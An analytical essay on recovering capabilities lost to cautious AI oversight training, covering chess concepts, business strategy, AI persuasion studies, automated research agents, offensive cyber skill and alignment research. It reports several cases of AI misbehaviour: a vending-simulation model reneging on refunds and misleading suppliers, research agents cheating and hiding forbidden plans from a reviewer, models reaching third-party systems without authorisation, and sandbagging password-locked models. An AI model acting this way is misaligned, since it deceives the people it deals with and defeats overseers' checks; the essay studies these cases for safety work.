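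Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles. Even if half came before the teaching and half after, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 15 points, so the smallest gain is weak evidence by itself. The study also had no comparison group of untaught players, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles at the end. Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary.

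The grandmasters' answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's. This standard is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero had proved its strength by winning games. No adviser on mergers has a comparable record, so a student who learned to agree with one might learn only the adviser's habits.

The test with the second network is closer to vetted reintroduction than the lessons for grandmasters are, because one model learned from examples supplied by another. It shows that some strategic ideas can pass between models this way, but it doesn't measure what share can, because the researchers discarded every concept the second network failed to learn. Cautious training had not held that network back, either.

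The lessons for grandmasters also suggest that developers could teach the overseer instead. An overseer who has learned a concept can approve moves that depend on it, so the main model would not have to copy anything from an explorer.

This works only for concepts that people can learn. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to the model's playing strength. Strong play may therefore depend partly on concepts that chess players have no words for. Some of these concepts may still be learnable, as AlphaZero's apparently were.

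### Strategy outside games

Business and policy decisions are harder to check than chess moves because they are rare, their results arrive slowly, and many other things affect those results. Historical records can also mislead, because the companies that adopt a strategy differ from those that don't. Suppose half of all companies are strong and succeed 70% of the time whatever they do, while the other half succeed 30% of the time. A fashionable strategy has no effect at all, but 80% of the strong companies adopt it and only 20% of the weak ones. The success rate among adopters is then

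$$0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.3=62\%$$

and among the others it is 38%. A verifier that relied on this record would credit a useless strategy with a gain of 24 points. A developer could correct for the companies' strength if somebody had measured it, but much of what makes a company strong never appears in its accounts.

When a decision can be repeated, experiments avoid this problem. For example, a retailer can try a new pricing rule in 50 randomly chosen shops and compare them with 50 others.

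Simulated businesses produce results faster. In Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, a language model runs an imaginary vending-machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and writing to suppliers. The second version starts the model with $500 and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous best model.

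The model had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it sometimes acted dishonestly. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers to get better prices. A developer who chose demonstrations by final balance would have taught the main model these habits along with skill at ordering and pricing.

Some dishonesty in a business simulator is easy to filter out, because the simulator records everything. Software can compare the refunds a model promised with the payments it made. A misleading remark to a supplier is harder to find, since somebody has to know what was true at the time. The simulator also leaves out many of the consequences dishonesty has in real business, such as lawsuits and a bad reputation.

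A developer also needs an explorer that gets better at strategy, and note-taking alone may not be enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Epoch AI in which leading models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, played a complex board game and could write down what they had learned. After 30 attempts, they had not improved. Reinforcement learning might have succeeded because, unlike note-taking, it changes the models' weights. But it usually needs a great many games, and no company can provide that many mergers for training.

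The strategic ability lost to cautious training therefore looks recoverable in games and partly recoverable for decisions that an organisation makes often enough to test. For rare decisions, the loss will probably last as long as overseers cannot judge a strategy's merit. They can still check parts of a rare decision, such as a merger plan's arithmetic, legality and shorter-term forecasts. These checks can eliminate bad plans, but an unfamiliar plan that passes them all may still be wrong about what matters most.

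### How much more persuasive AI systems are

An overseer who approves a persuader's messages one at a time would reject or undervalue a harmless-looking question that sets up an appeal five messages later. This could be a loss or equally a protection, because good teachers and negotiators work this way, but so do manipulators.

Effects on attitudes and behaviour are easier to measure than the effects of a business strategy, because an experimenter can repeat the conversation with thousands of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations in which 6,923 people talked with either an AI system or a human. In the first three of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them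 whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows, in percentage points, each group's effect compared with the control conversations and how much larger the AI systems' effect was.

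| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement | AI systems' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Studying a stronger performer apparently helped these debaters much less than it helped the grandmasters, although the tests are too different for a close comparison.

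The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the AI system increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The AI systems' advantage probably came from the amount they could write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation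 in persuasiveness. But the constraint changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show how much the claims themselves contributed.

If the number of claims is the main cause, cautious training might give up little of this advantage. An overseer can easily understand the strategy of offering many relevant facts quickly, and can approve each message. The capability given up would then be in subtler approaches, perhaps ones that develop over weeks of conversation, which the researchers did not measure. They also instructed the AI systems to provide information, rather than training them to persuade. These results are therefore a poor guide to what unrestricted training would add.

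### Checking persuasion for honesty

The effect of a persuasive strategy can be measured only as an average over many people. If changes in agreement have a standard deviation of 20 points across people, a developer would need about 1,600 conversations with each strategy to reliably distinguish one that moves people by 10 points on average from one that moves them by 12. A large change in one conversation is weak evidence of skill, since the participant may have been easy to persuade. Verification therefore requires testing a whole strategy on many people before developers take demonstrations from it.

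Measuring persuasion immediately after the conversation also overstates its lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among participants from the first three experiments who responded, a median of ten months after their conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. Detecting the smaller difference takes about fourteen times as many participants, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. In the charity experiment, neither the AI systems nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

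Effectiveness can still be recovered with enough participants and time. Honesty is harder to check, and participants' own judgments help little. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up ($r=0.05$). Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

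An earlier study led by Kobi Hackenburg, published in *Science* in 2025, tested what makes political conversations with AI systems persuasive. Additional training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changes to the prompt increased it by up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. A developer who measured recovery by attitude change alone would probably count some of the inaccuracy as recovered capability.

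Fact-checking can remove part of the problem, but conversations with many claims are hard to get entirely right. If each claim is accurate 95% of the time, independently of the others, a conversation with 12 claims is entirely accurate 54% of the time, and one with 37 claims only 15% of the time. Each claim would have to be accurate about 99.7% of the time for 90% of conversations with 37 claims to be free of errors. At 95% accuracy, dropping every conversation that contains an error would remove most of the demonstrations with many claims, which may be the most persuasive. Correcting the errors would keep more of them, but the developer would then have to test the corrected strategy again.

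A message can mislead even when every claim in it is true. An appeal for a charity might describe only its most successful project, or mention a deadline that does not matter. One could check for this by telling participants afterwards what the persuader left out and which techniques it used, then asking whether they would like their donation back. If many would, the method was probably not acceptable. This check depends on the quality of the explanation, and whoever writes it must already recognise the techniques. An overseer who could do that might have been able to judge them without the experiment.

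The loss in persuasion therefore looks partial. Developers can measure effectiveness and remove false statements, but they can't reliably separate influence that people would accept on reflection from influence they would resent. Some may decide not to recover the lost capability. Hackenburg and colleagues have withheld most of their transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because transcripts labelled with their effect on participants could be used to train persuasion models. Vetted reintroduction would need the same kind of dataset.

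### Research towards a fixed target

Research includes both tasks with clear measures of success and decisions about what to study and what the results mean. An overseer who judges a research agent's steps by how promising they look would pass up experiments that look odd but turn out to work. When the target is fixed, a developer can recover much of what is lost by running the experiments.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that make smaller models less prone to ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about half an hour per attempt, and shared their results.

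Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{1-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. This mean punishes lopsided results. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third gets 0.15, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.40. An agent therefore gains little by exploiting one weak benchmark.

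The best methods also worked in settings the agents had not optimised for. For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Selected methods remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour, they did better than the untrained model in almost every case.

The procedure resembles the exploring and checking steps of vetted reintroduction. Before each training run, an agent had to explain its method in a short paper that contained no results, and a monitor checked that the code matched the description. This meant an overseer could judge the method before knowing how well it worked. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, another model judged the methods. It enforced rules about data and honesty but did not require anyone to understand why a method should succeed.

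Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten behaviours. The researchers spent up to eight hours on an idea but could not run experiments or revise it. The best agent-made method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison favours the agents because they could learn from their failures and because the winning method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random measurement error, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard errors above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

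A separate monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for its behaviour, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from cheating. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor may have missed some cheating, so the true rate could be above 2.4%.

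The agents needed little originality. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, following an approach from the literature. When the researchers added a judge that accepted only novel proposals, scores on the main benchmarks were at least as good. In the provoked conversations, the more novel method did much better against power seeking but worse against flattery. The agents could evidently find some useful but unusual methods, and a verifier could recognise them.

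People supplied some of the research judgement in this project by choosing the ten behaviours and checking that the benchmarks measured them. This mattered a great deal, because methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise. But starting the agents from human research ideas made no difference to their results. For research of this kind, losses from cautious training look largely recoverable once somebody has chosen good measures.

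### Research without a fixed target

Agents did much worse when a project's success depended on deciding what to test. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and asked each paper's authors to review the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resemble its training data.

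Each agent, again built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to processors for experiments. It did the engineering without human help, apart from one software fault. The researchers who wrote the original papers nonetheless rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper received a 2 and the second a 1.

The two agents' first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, treated the failures as decisive, and moved on to something less ambitious. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

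Criticism did not help the agents much. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Their own reviewing model never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, yet neither agent started again with a new approach.

It is unclear whether such a reviewer could serve as a verifier. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it reviewed only bad papers, so nobody can tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything. If it rejects everything, it would never supply a demonstration. To find out, developers would have to test it on good papers it had not seen in training, including some whose approach looked strange at first.

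The rejections also call for caution, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions and may have preferred those. Some of the researchers who ran the study were already publicly sceptical that AI systems would soon improve themselves rapidly, as the paper discloses. Still, the faults were plain enough that another reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared, although this agent found more realistic data.

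The agents behaved quite honestly. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence counted against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. But the agents lacked a sense of when an idea deserved a better test.

This is a problem for vetted reintroduction, because nobody had trained these agents under conservative oversight. If unrestricted models don't have good research judgement, an explorer can't demonstrate it, and the recovery fraction is undefined. That could change with better models or with training on long research projects. It is currently unknown how much research judgement cautious training would give up.

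Interpreting research is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that research made up of hard-to-supervise tasks can contain systematic errors that both the agents and their human overseers miss. If developers used a paper with such an error as a demonstration, the cautious model would learn the faulty reasoning, and the same overseers would probably miss the error in the re-test too.

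### Predicting results and reception

Another way to train research judgement is to have a model predict which ideas will work, as Jiaxin Wen and colleagues did in 2025. They collected pairs of ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for the same task, and trained a version of GPT-4.1 to predict which would score higher on benchmarks. With a tool for searching papers, the model was right on 77% of new pairs. It scored 64.4% on a set of questions about language processing, compared with 48.9% for human experts. It was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished ideas.

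A predictor like this can save effort by ranking which experiments to run first, and Chen and colleagues suggest developing such forecasters for experiments that take days. It would be a weak verifier by itself. Suppose 5% of ideas are good, and a predictor accepts 77% of the good ones and rejects 77% of the bad ones. Only about 15% of the ideas it accepts will be good. If both rates are 63.6%, the share is about 8%. These figures are only a rough guide, because comparing two ideas is a different task from accepting or rejecting one.

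The larger limitation is that people had already decided which ideas were worth testing and on which benchmarks. The predictor learns which of two ideas performs better, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study mainly needed help choosing which question to pursue and deciding when to give up on it. Published experiments also include few abandoned projects, which would be the best examples for learning when to stop.

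A paper's reception reflects more of what matters, because reviewers and readers respond to the choice of question as well as the result. In 2026, Jingqi Tong and colleagues trained a judge on pairs of papers from the same field and period, one cited much more than the other, and then used it to reward a second model for proposing research ideas. A model trained this way may learn something about which problems other researchers find useful, but it may also learn to propose fashionable topics, which attract citations even when the work is mediocre.

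Conference decisions are a noisy target. Kirgis and colleagues describe how, in 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A model that reproduced one committee's decisions perfectly would have matched the other's only about three-quarters of the time.

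More data would average out that randomness, but not the preferences that reviewers share. If a whole field undervalues an approach, papers that use it receive poor reviews and few citations for years, and a model trained on that record will learn to undervalue it too. Developers could check for this by testing the model on papers that reviewers rejected but later researchers found important, giving it only information from before opinion changed. But there are few such papers, and the test would leave out good ideas that nobody has recognised yet.

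## How uneven recovery changes what a model is good at

If developers can check proofs far more reliably than research plans, vetted reintroduction will restore more skill at proving theorems than at choosing research. A model that had lost ability evenly across domains might then do technical work well but be poor at deciding which work to do. The first skills to return would not necessarily be the ones its overseers most wanted back.

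### A five-domain example

As a hypothetical example, suppose an unrestricted model scores 80 in each of five domains and a conservatively trained one scores 60. If re-teaching recovers a fraction $R$ of the 20-point gap in a domain, the score there rises to $60+20R$.

| Domain | Recovery fraction | Score after re-teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 0.9 | 78 |
| Code | 0.7 | 74 |
| Simulated science | 0.5 | 70 |
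| Research judgement | 0.2 | 64 |
| Strategy | 0.1 | 62 |

The loss was even across domains, but the scores now span 16 points. The average score, 69.6, is almost halfway back to 80, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the change in the model's capability profile (its level of ability in each domain).

A real profile would be harder to interpret. Points on a proof benchmark and a strategy test are not equivalent, so comparing recovery fractions, which measure each domain's recovery against its own loss, is safer. Unrestricted models are also uneven, which researchers call the jagged frontier. *MetaRSI / RSI2*, a paper on self-improving AI systems by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), compares six pairs of benchmarks and finds that models score 35 to 83 points lower on tests of practice in a field than on tests of knowledge about it. Most of those pairs combine results from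 different systems, so the range is approximate. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to reducing such unevenness.

The loss from cautious training may be uneven too. Suppose it takes only 4 points from proofs, because a checker can judge a whole proof at once, but 20 from strategy, leaving scores of 76 and 60. With the same recovery fractions, re-teaching raises them to 79.6 and 62. The gap is now 17.6 points, but 16 of those existed before re-teaching. A developer therefore needs to measure the cautious model's profile as well as those of the unrestricted and re-taught models.

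A model's ability can vary similarly within one domain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, concludes that whether somebody can check the result matters more than how difficult the task is. Models do well when they can run tests or reproduce a crash. Elsewhere their mistakes, such as incorrect documentation or tests that check very little, tend to go unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes models as strong at generating code and weak at architectural decisions. A model that scores 74 for code overall could score much higher for writing functions and much lower for deciding how a large system should fit together.

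### Transfer and repeated rounds

Transfer from the checked domains would narrow the spread if it raised the two open-ended scores, research judgement and strategy. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics captured between 6% and 71% of the available improvement in ordinary conversation. If transfer closed 6% of the remaining gap in the two open-ended domains, their scores would rise to about 65 and 63, leaving a spread of 15 points. If it closed 71%, both would reach about 75 and the spread would fall to 8 points, with simulated science the weakest domain.

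The lower figure is probably the better guide for a model that already follows instructions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations could also lower the two open-ended scores. If each dropped by 3 points, strategy would fall to 59, below its level before re-teaching, and the spread would grow to 19.

Repeated rounds widen the spread if the ceiling keeps rising. Suppose each new generation of unrestricted models gains another 20 points in every domain, on a scale with no upper limit, and the cautious models gain only what vetted reintroduction restores. After $n$ rounds, the distance between proofs and strategy is

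$$20n\,(0.9-0.1)=16n$$

After three rounds, the unrestricted model scores 120 everywhere, while the cautious one scores 114 on proofs and 66 on strategy.

If the ceiling stayed at 80, more rounds could narrow the spread, because proofs would have only 2 points left to regain. But strategy would catch up only if later rounds found good strategies that earlier ones had missed, and the same verifier would probably reject most of those strategies again.

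Some evidence suggests that self-improvement is concentrated where checking is easy. Tan and colleagues counted 55 improvement loops, in which a system learns from checks on its own work, across 22 domains. All but two relied on executable tests, exact answers, simulation, or reproducing a reported result. Eight domains had no loops. When the researchers expanded the count from 22 loops to 55 in August 2026, none of the added loops needed a check more demanding than a simulation.

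Lack of knowledge does not seem to explain this. In economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, models scored between 68 and 81 on subject knowledge, similar to their scores in domains with many loops. Domains that were harder to check had fewer loops even after Tan and colleagues controlled for models' ability (a partial correlation of −0.67). Once they controlled for difficulty of checking, ability was no longer a statistically significant predictor of the number of loops.

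These correlations cover only 17 domains, and the researchers, who were presenting their own self-improvement system, assigned the difficulty ratings themselves. The count also shows where people have built loops, not how much the models gained from them. This evidence makes a widening spread plausible but doesn't show how fast it would widen.

### Technical output and the judgement that directs it

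More technical skill without better judgement can make a model more useful or more harmful, depending on how much misguided work wastes. Suppose a model completes 100 projects a year, of which 20 are worth doing. If each worthwhile project is worth 10 units and each of the others wastes people's time worth 1 unit, the year's work is worth $200-80=120$ units. Doubling the output doubles this to 240. But if each misguided project wastes 3 units, the year's work is worth $200-240=-40$ units, and doubling the output doubles the loss.

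Misguided projects take up more time when people have to study them closely to find out what is wrong. According to *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026), experts have to judge whether a result is new, whether it explains anything, and where a physical approximation stops being valid. If a model goes from 20 results a month to 100 and an expert needs two hours to assess each one, the assessment work grows from 40 hours a month to 200. Without the extra 160 hours, experts will either ignore most of the results or read them too quickly.

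The unrestricted agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also had this imbalance, so cautious training would not be its only cause. Vetted reintroduction would reproduce the imbalance, and would increase it if cautious training had also removed some research judgement.

### Offensive cyber skill

Skill at breaking into computers could return early because much of it is easy to check. An explorer can practise on copies of vulnerable software, and a program can confirm whether it got in. Defence is harder to verify because a good patch has to stop every variant of an attack without breaking anything else, while one successful run is enough to prove that an attack works. Developers who restored whatever was easiest to check would tend to restore offensive skills before defensive ones. Some offensive work is also hard to check, though, such as staying hidden for months in a network whose defenders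 are looking for intruders.

Overseers may have withheld approval from attacks because they understood them well. In that case, the missing skill does not count as forgone capability, and the acceptability check should exclude the explorer's attacks from the training set. The skill could still return through ordinary programming demonstrations, because finding a bug that crashes a program is similar to finding one that lets an attacker in.

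Current models can already break into real systems. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts from cyber evaluations. The search missed the fourth, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured evaluation environment gave the models in the first three incidents access to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online. The models in the first three incidents and in the institute's test were deliberately run without their usual cyber safeguards; the post does not cover the January incident.

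The incidents matter for the exploring step because they show that a model can reach systems outside an environment built to test attacks. They are not evidence about uneven recovery, since nobody had trained these models cautiously. A verifier could reject any run that touched a system outside a permitted list and so keep it out of the training set, but the intrusion would already have happened.

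### Why alignment research might fall behind

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, includes a lot of work that is hard to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research and help assess whether their successors are safe. The plan produces an overall estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

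The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Checking a proof is crisp because experts can agree on whether it is correct, while interpreting an experiment is fuzzy because they may disagree about what it implies. People judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. They can recognise a bus in a picture, for instance, even though nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture show one. The paper is concerned with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers cannot safely release a dangerous model to see what it does, so they have to infer its behaviour from indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

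Another such task is combining results that share assumptions. Suppose a safe model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten tests and an unsafe one has a 20% chance, and that the two kinds of model are equally likely beforehand. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is unsafe is about one in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, in which case any model would pass them. The chance that the model is unsafe is then

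$$\frac{0.95\times0.2^{10}+0.05}{(0.95\times0.2^{10}+0.05)+(0.95\times0.8^{10}+0.05)}\approx 25\%$$

No individual test result has changed. The only difference is that the tests can now fail together.

Human researchers also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an agent's mistakes could be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may make mistakes that few people would make, such as choosing a file name from which the model can tell it is being tested for scheming. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share errors. They can produce more research than people have time to review, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.

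Later experiments usually expose errors in physics, but an unjustified assurance in alignment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers, but they can't measure that transfer without some way to judge the harder tasks. They could also break a difficult judgement into smaller ones, but some of those will still be fuzzy, and existing methods can't recombine answers well when their errors are related.

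The paper is about agents in general, not cautiously trained ones. Vetted reintroduction could add to the problem if it restored the ability to run experiments before the ability to interpret them. Conservative oversight doesn't avoid the problem, because it also trains on human approval.

### Three kinds of research

Much of the disagreement is about how much alignment research is this hard to judge. Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

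- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a clear quantitative measure improved. Much work on making AI systems more capable is of this kind, as is reducing a model's measured rate of flattery.
- In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Mathematics belongs here too, because people have reliable ways of checking it.
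- In conceptual research, they have neither experiments nor formal methods to rely on, and have to think and argue. Philosophy and futurism are examples, and so are some overall plans for making advanced AI safe.

The categories depend on how people can check the work, not on how much thought it takes. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions.

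He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that resembles normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He proposes automating the empirical research first, then using it to run many experiments on oversight methods and on tools for examining a model's internal workings. Better methods would make conceptual work easier to judge.

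In the five-domain example, developers could use the skills that recover well to build verifiers for those that don't, which is a good reason not to treat the differences in recovery as permanent. But experiments on oversight need questions with known answers, and the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. People can also check an objection that a model raises far more easily than its assurance that there are no others.

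*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* replies that other fields have the same difficulty. Nobody can wait for a drug to finish clinical trials before each training update, and even in machine learning a method can improve one benchmark without being useful. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to teach models research judgement, and the techniques may work for safety research too. The essay concedes that if developers can train only on narrow, easily checked outcomes, capabilities work will probably speed up somewhat more than safety work. Vetted reintroduction with today's verifiers looks a lot like that case.

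Chen and colleagues partly answer the pessimists with their experiments. They chose well-characterised failures because benchmarks could measure success, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for this choice. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Sonnet found a method within 60 hours that closed 65% of the gap to perfect safety scores, compared with 72% for the released model. The method used about 2,400 training examples.

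This is impressive, but it concerns the part of alignment research that is easiest to check. Anthropic says that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that it did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. That result is closer to what Carlsmith hopes for because it concerns oversight itself, although performance on this problem is also scored numerically.

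Alignment research could improve and still fall behind capabilities research. Suppose capabilities work depends 80% on coding skill and 20% on research judgement, while alignment work depends equally on both. With the invented scores of 74 for coding and 64 for judgement, a model would score 72 at capabilities work and 69 at alignment work, up from 60 at both. If a project is only as good as its weakest part, the model would score 64 at both, and alignment would not fall behind. The size of the disadvantage therefore depends on how far coding skill can make up for poor judgement, which nobody has measured for either kind of work.

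### Skills that overseers may want left out

An uneven profile may be safer than an even one. If a model persuades people by methods its overseer can't follow, the overseer can't tell whether it is manipulating them. Long-range strategy is useful to a company, but it would also help a model work against its overseers. Carlsmith lists planning ability, awareness of its own situation and long-term goals among the things a model would need to scheme. He suggests avoiding them by giving AIs that do research limited tasks with short-term targets, and mentions MONA as one approach. On this view, conservative oversight is partly meant to produce the low scores for strategy and persuasion.

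The missing judgement could then come from people. Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. Their agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the hardware for training, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. An hour of human direction costs as much as about 38 hours of agent time, which is a reasonable price if it prevents a week of misguided work.

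Both arguments have limits. Uneven recovery leaves out skills that are hard to check, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones. It could restore a model's skill at attacking computers but not at patient teaching or honest negotiation. People can supply judgement only where their own is good, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about tasks where it isn't. Human direction is also hard to scale when agents produce ten times as much work.

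A related argument is that alignment research itself should be restricted, because it may require models to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. Carlsmith accepts that narrower scientific work would be safer in this respect, but he thinks the added risk is worth taking, partly because models trained on internet text have already encountered these subjects. But encountering a subject in text is different from practising it for thousands of rounds, so this does not settle whether to restore skill at strategy or persuasion.

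A developer who wants to leave out a dangerous skill should do so deliberately. If a model lacks skill at strategy only because the verifier was weak, that skill may return when somebody builds a better verifier, without anyone deciding that it should.

### What a developer could do

A developer could accept the spread in scores, cap how much capability vetted reintroduction restores, relax oversight in the open-ended domains, or invest in better verifiers. The table extends the invented example under three assumptions: the cap is 70 points, relaxed oversight raises both open-ended scores to 70, and better verifiers raise the recovery fractions for research judgement and strategy to 0.4 and 0.3.

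| Option | Proofs | Code | Simulated science | Research judgement | Strategy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the spread | 78 | 74 | 70 | 64 | 62 | 16 |
| Cap at 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 64 | 62 | 8 |
| Relax oversight | 78 | 74 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 8 |
| Better verifiers | 78 | 74 | 70 | 68 | 66 | 12 |

The cap and relaxed oversight produce the same spread, but the cap does so by making the model worse. A small spread is therefore a poor goal by itself. Nobody appears to have tested either option as a way to reduce the spread.

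Accepting the spread requires no further training, but people have to keep choosing the goals and reviewing the results. Reviewers could rate a random sample of finished projects, scoring separately how well the model did each one and how worthwhile it was. If the first score rises while the second falls, people are no longer directing the work well enough. A growing backlog of unreviewed results, or less time spent on each review, would be an earlier sign.

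Capping reintroduction sacrifices useful ability, since limiting a model's skill at proofs doesn't improve its strategy. A cap makes most sense for a specific dangerous skill, such as writing attacks on computer systems, or when people can't keep up with the model's output. To cap a skill, the developer would leave out demonstrations of it and test for it regularly during fine-tuning. If the model still gets better at writing attacks through transfer from ordinary programming, the cap is failing.

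A model can also score low on a skill it still has and could easily be trained to show, as the password-locked models often did. To check for this, the developer should fine-tune a contained copy of the capped model on a few demonstrations of the excluded skill. If the copy's score jumps, the cap hid the skill but didn't remove it.

Relaxing oversight could mean letting the model plan over more steps, or approving actions whose merit the overseer only partly understands. This takes little effort and might recover strategies that no verifier could identify. But it also brings back the incentive for multi-step hacking in the domains where people are least able to notice it. Some of the 8-point gain in strategy in the table might come from impressing the judge.

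To test whether the relaxation is working, the developer could have experts who played no part in training compare the model's work before and after the change. It could also set tasks that contain a known opportunity to cheat over several steps. The relaxation is failing if the training judge's scores rise while the experts see no improvement, or if the model starts taking those opportunities. This option looks like the worst of the four for rare, high-stakes decisions, because the experts may be no better than the overseer at seeing what is wrong.

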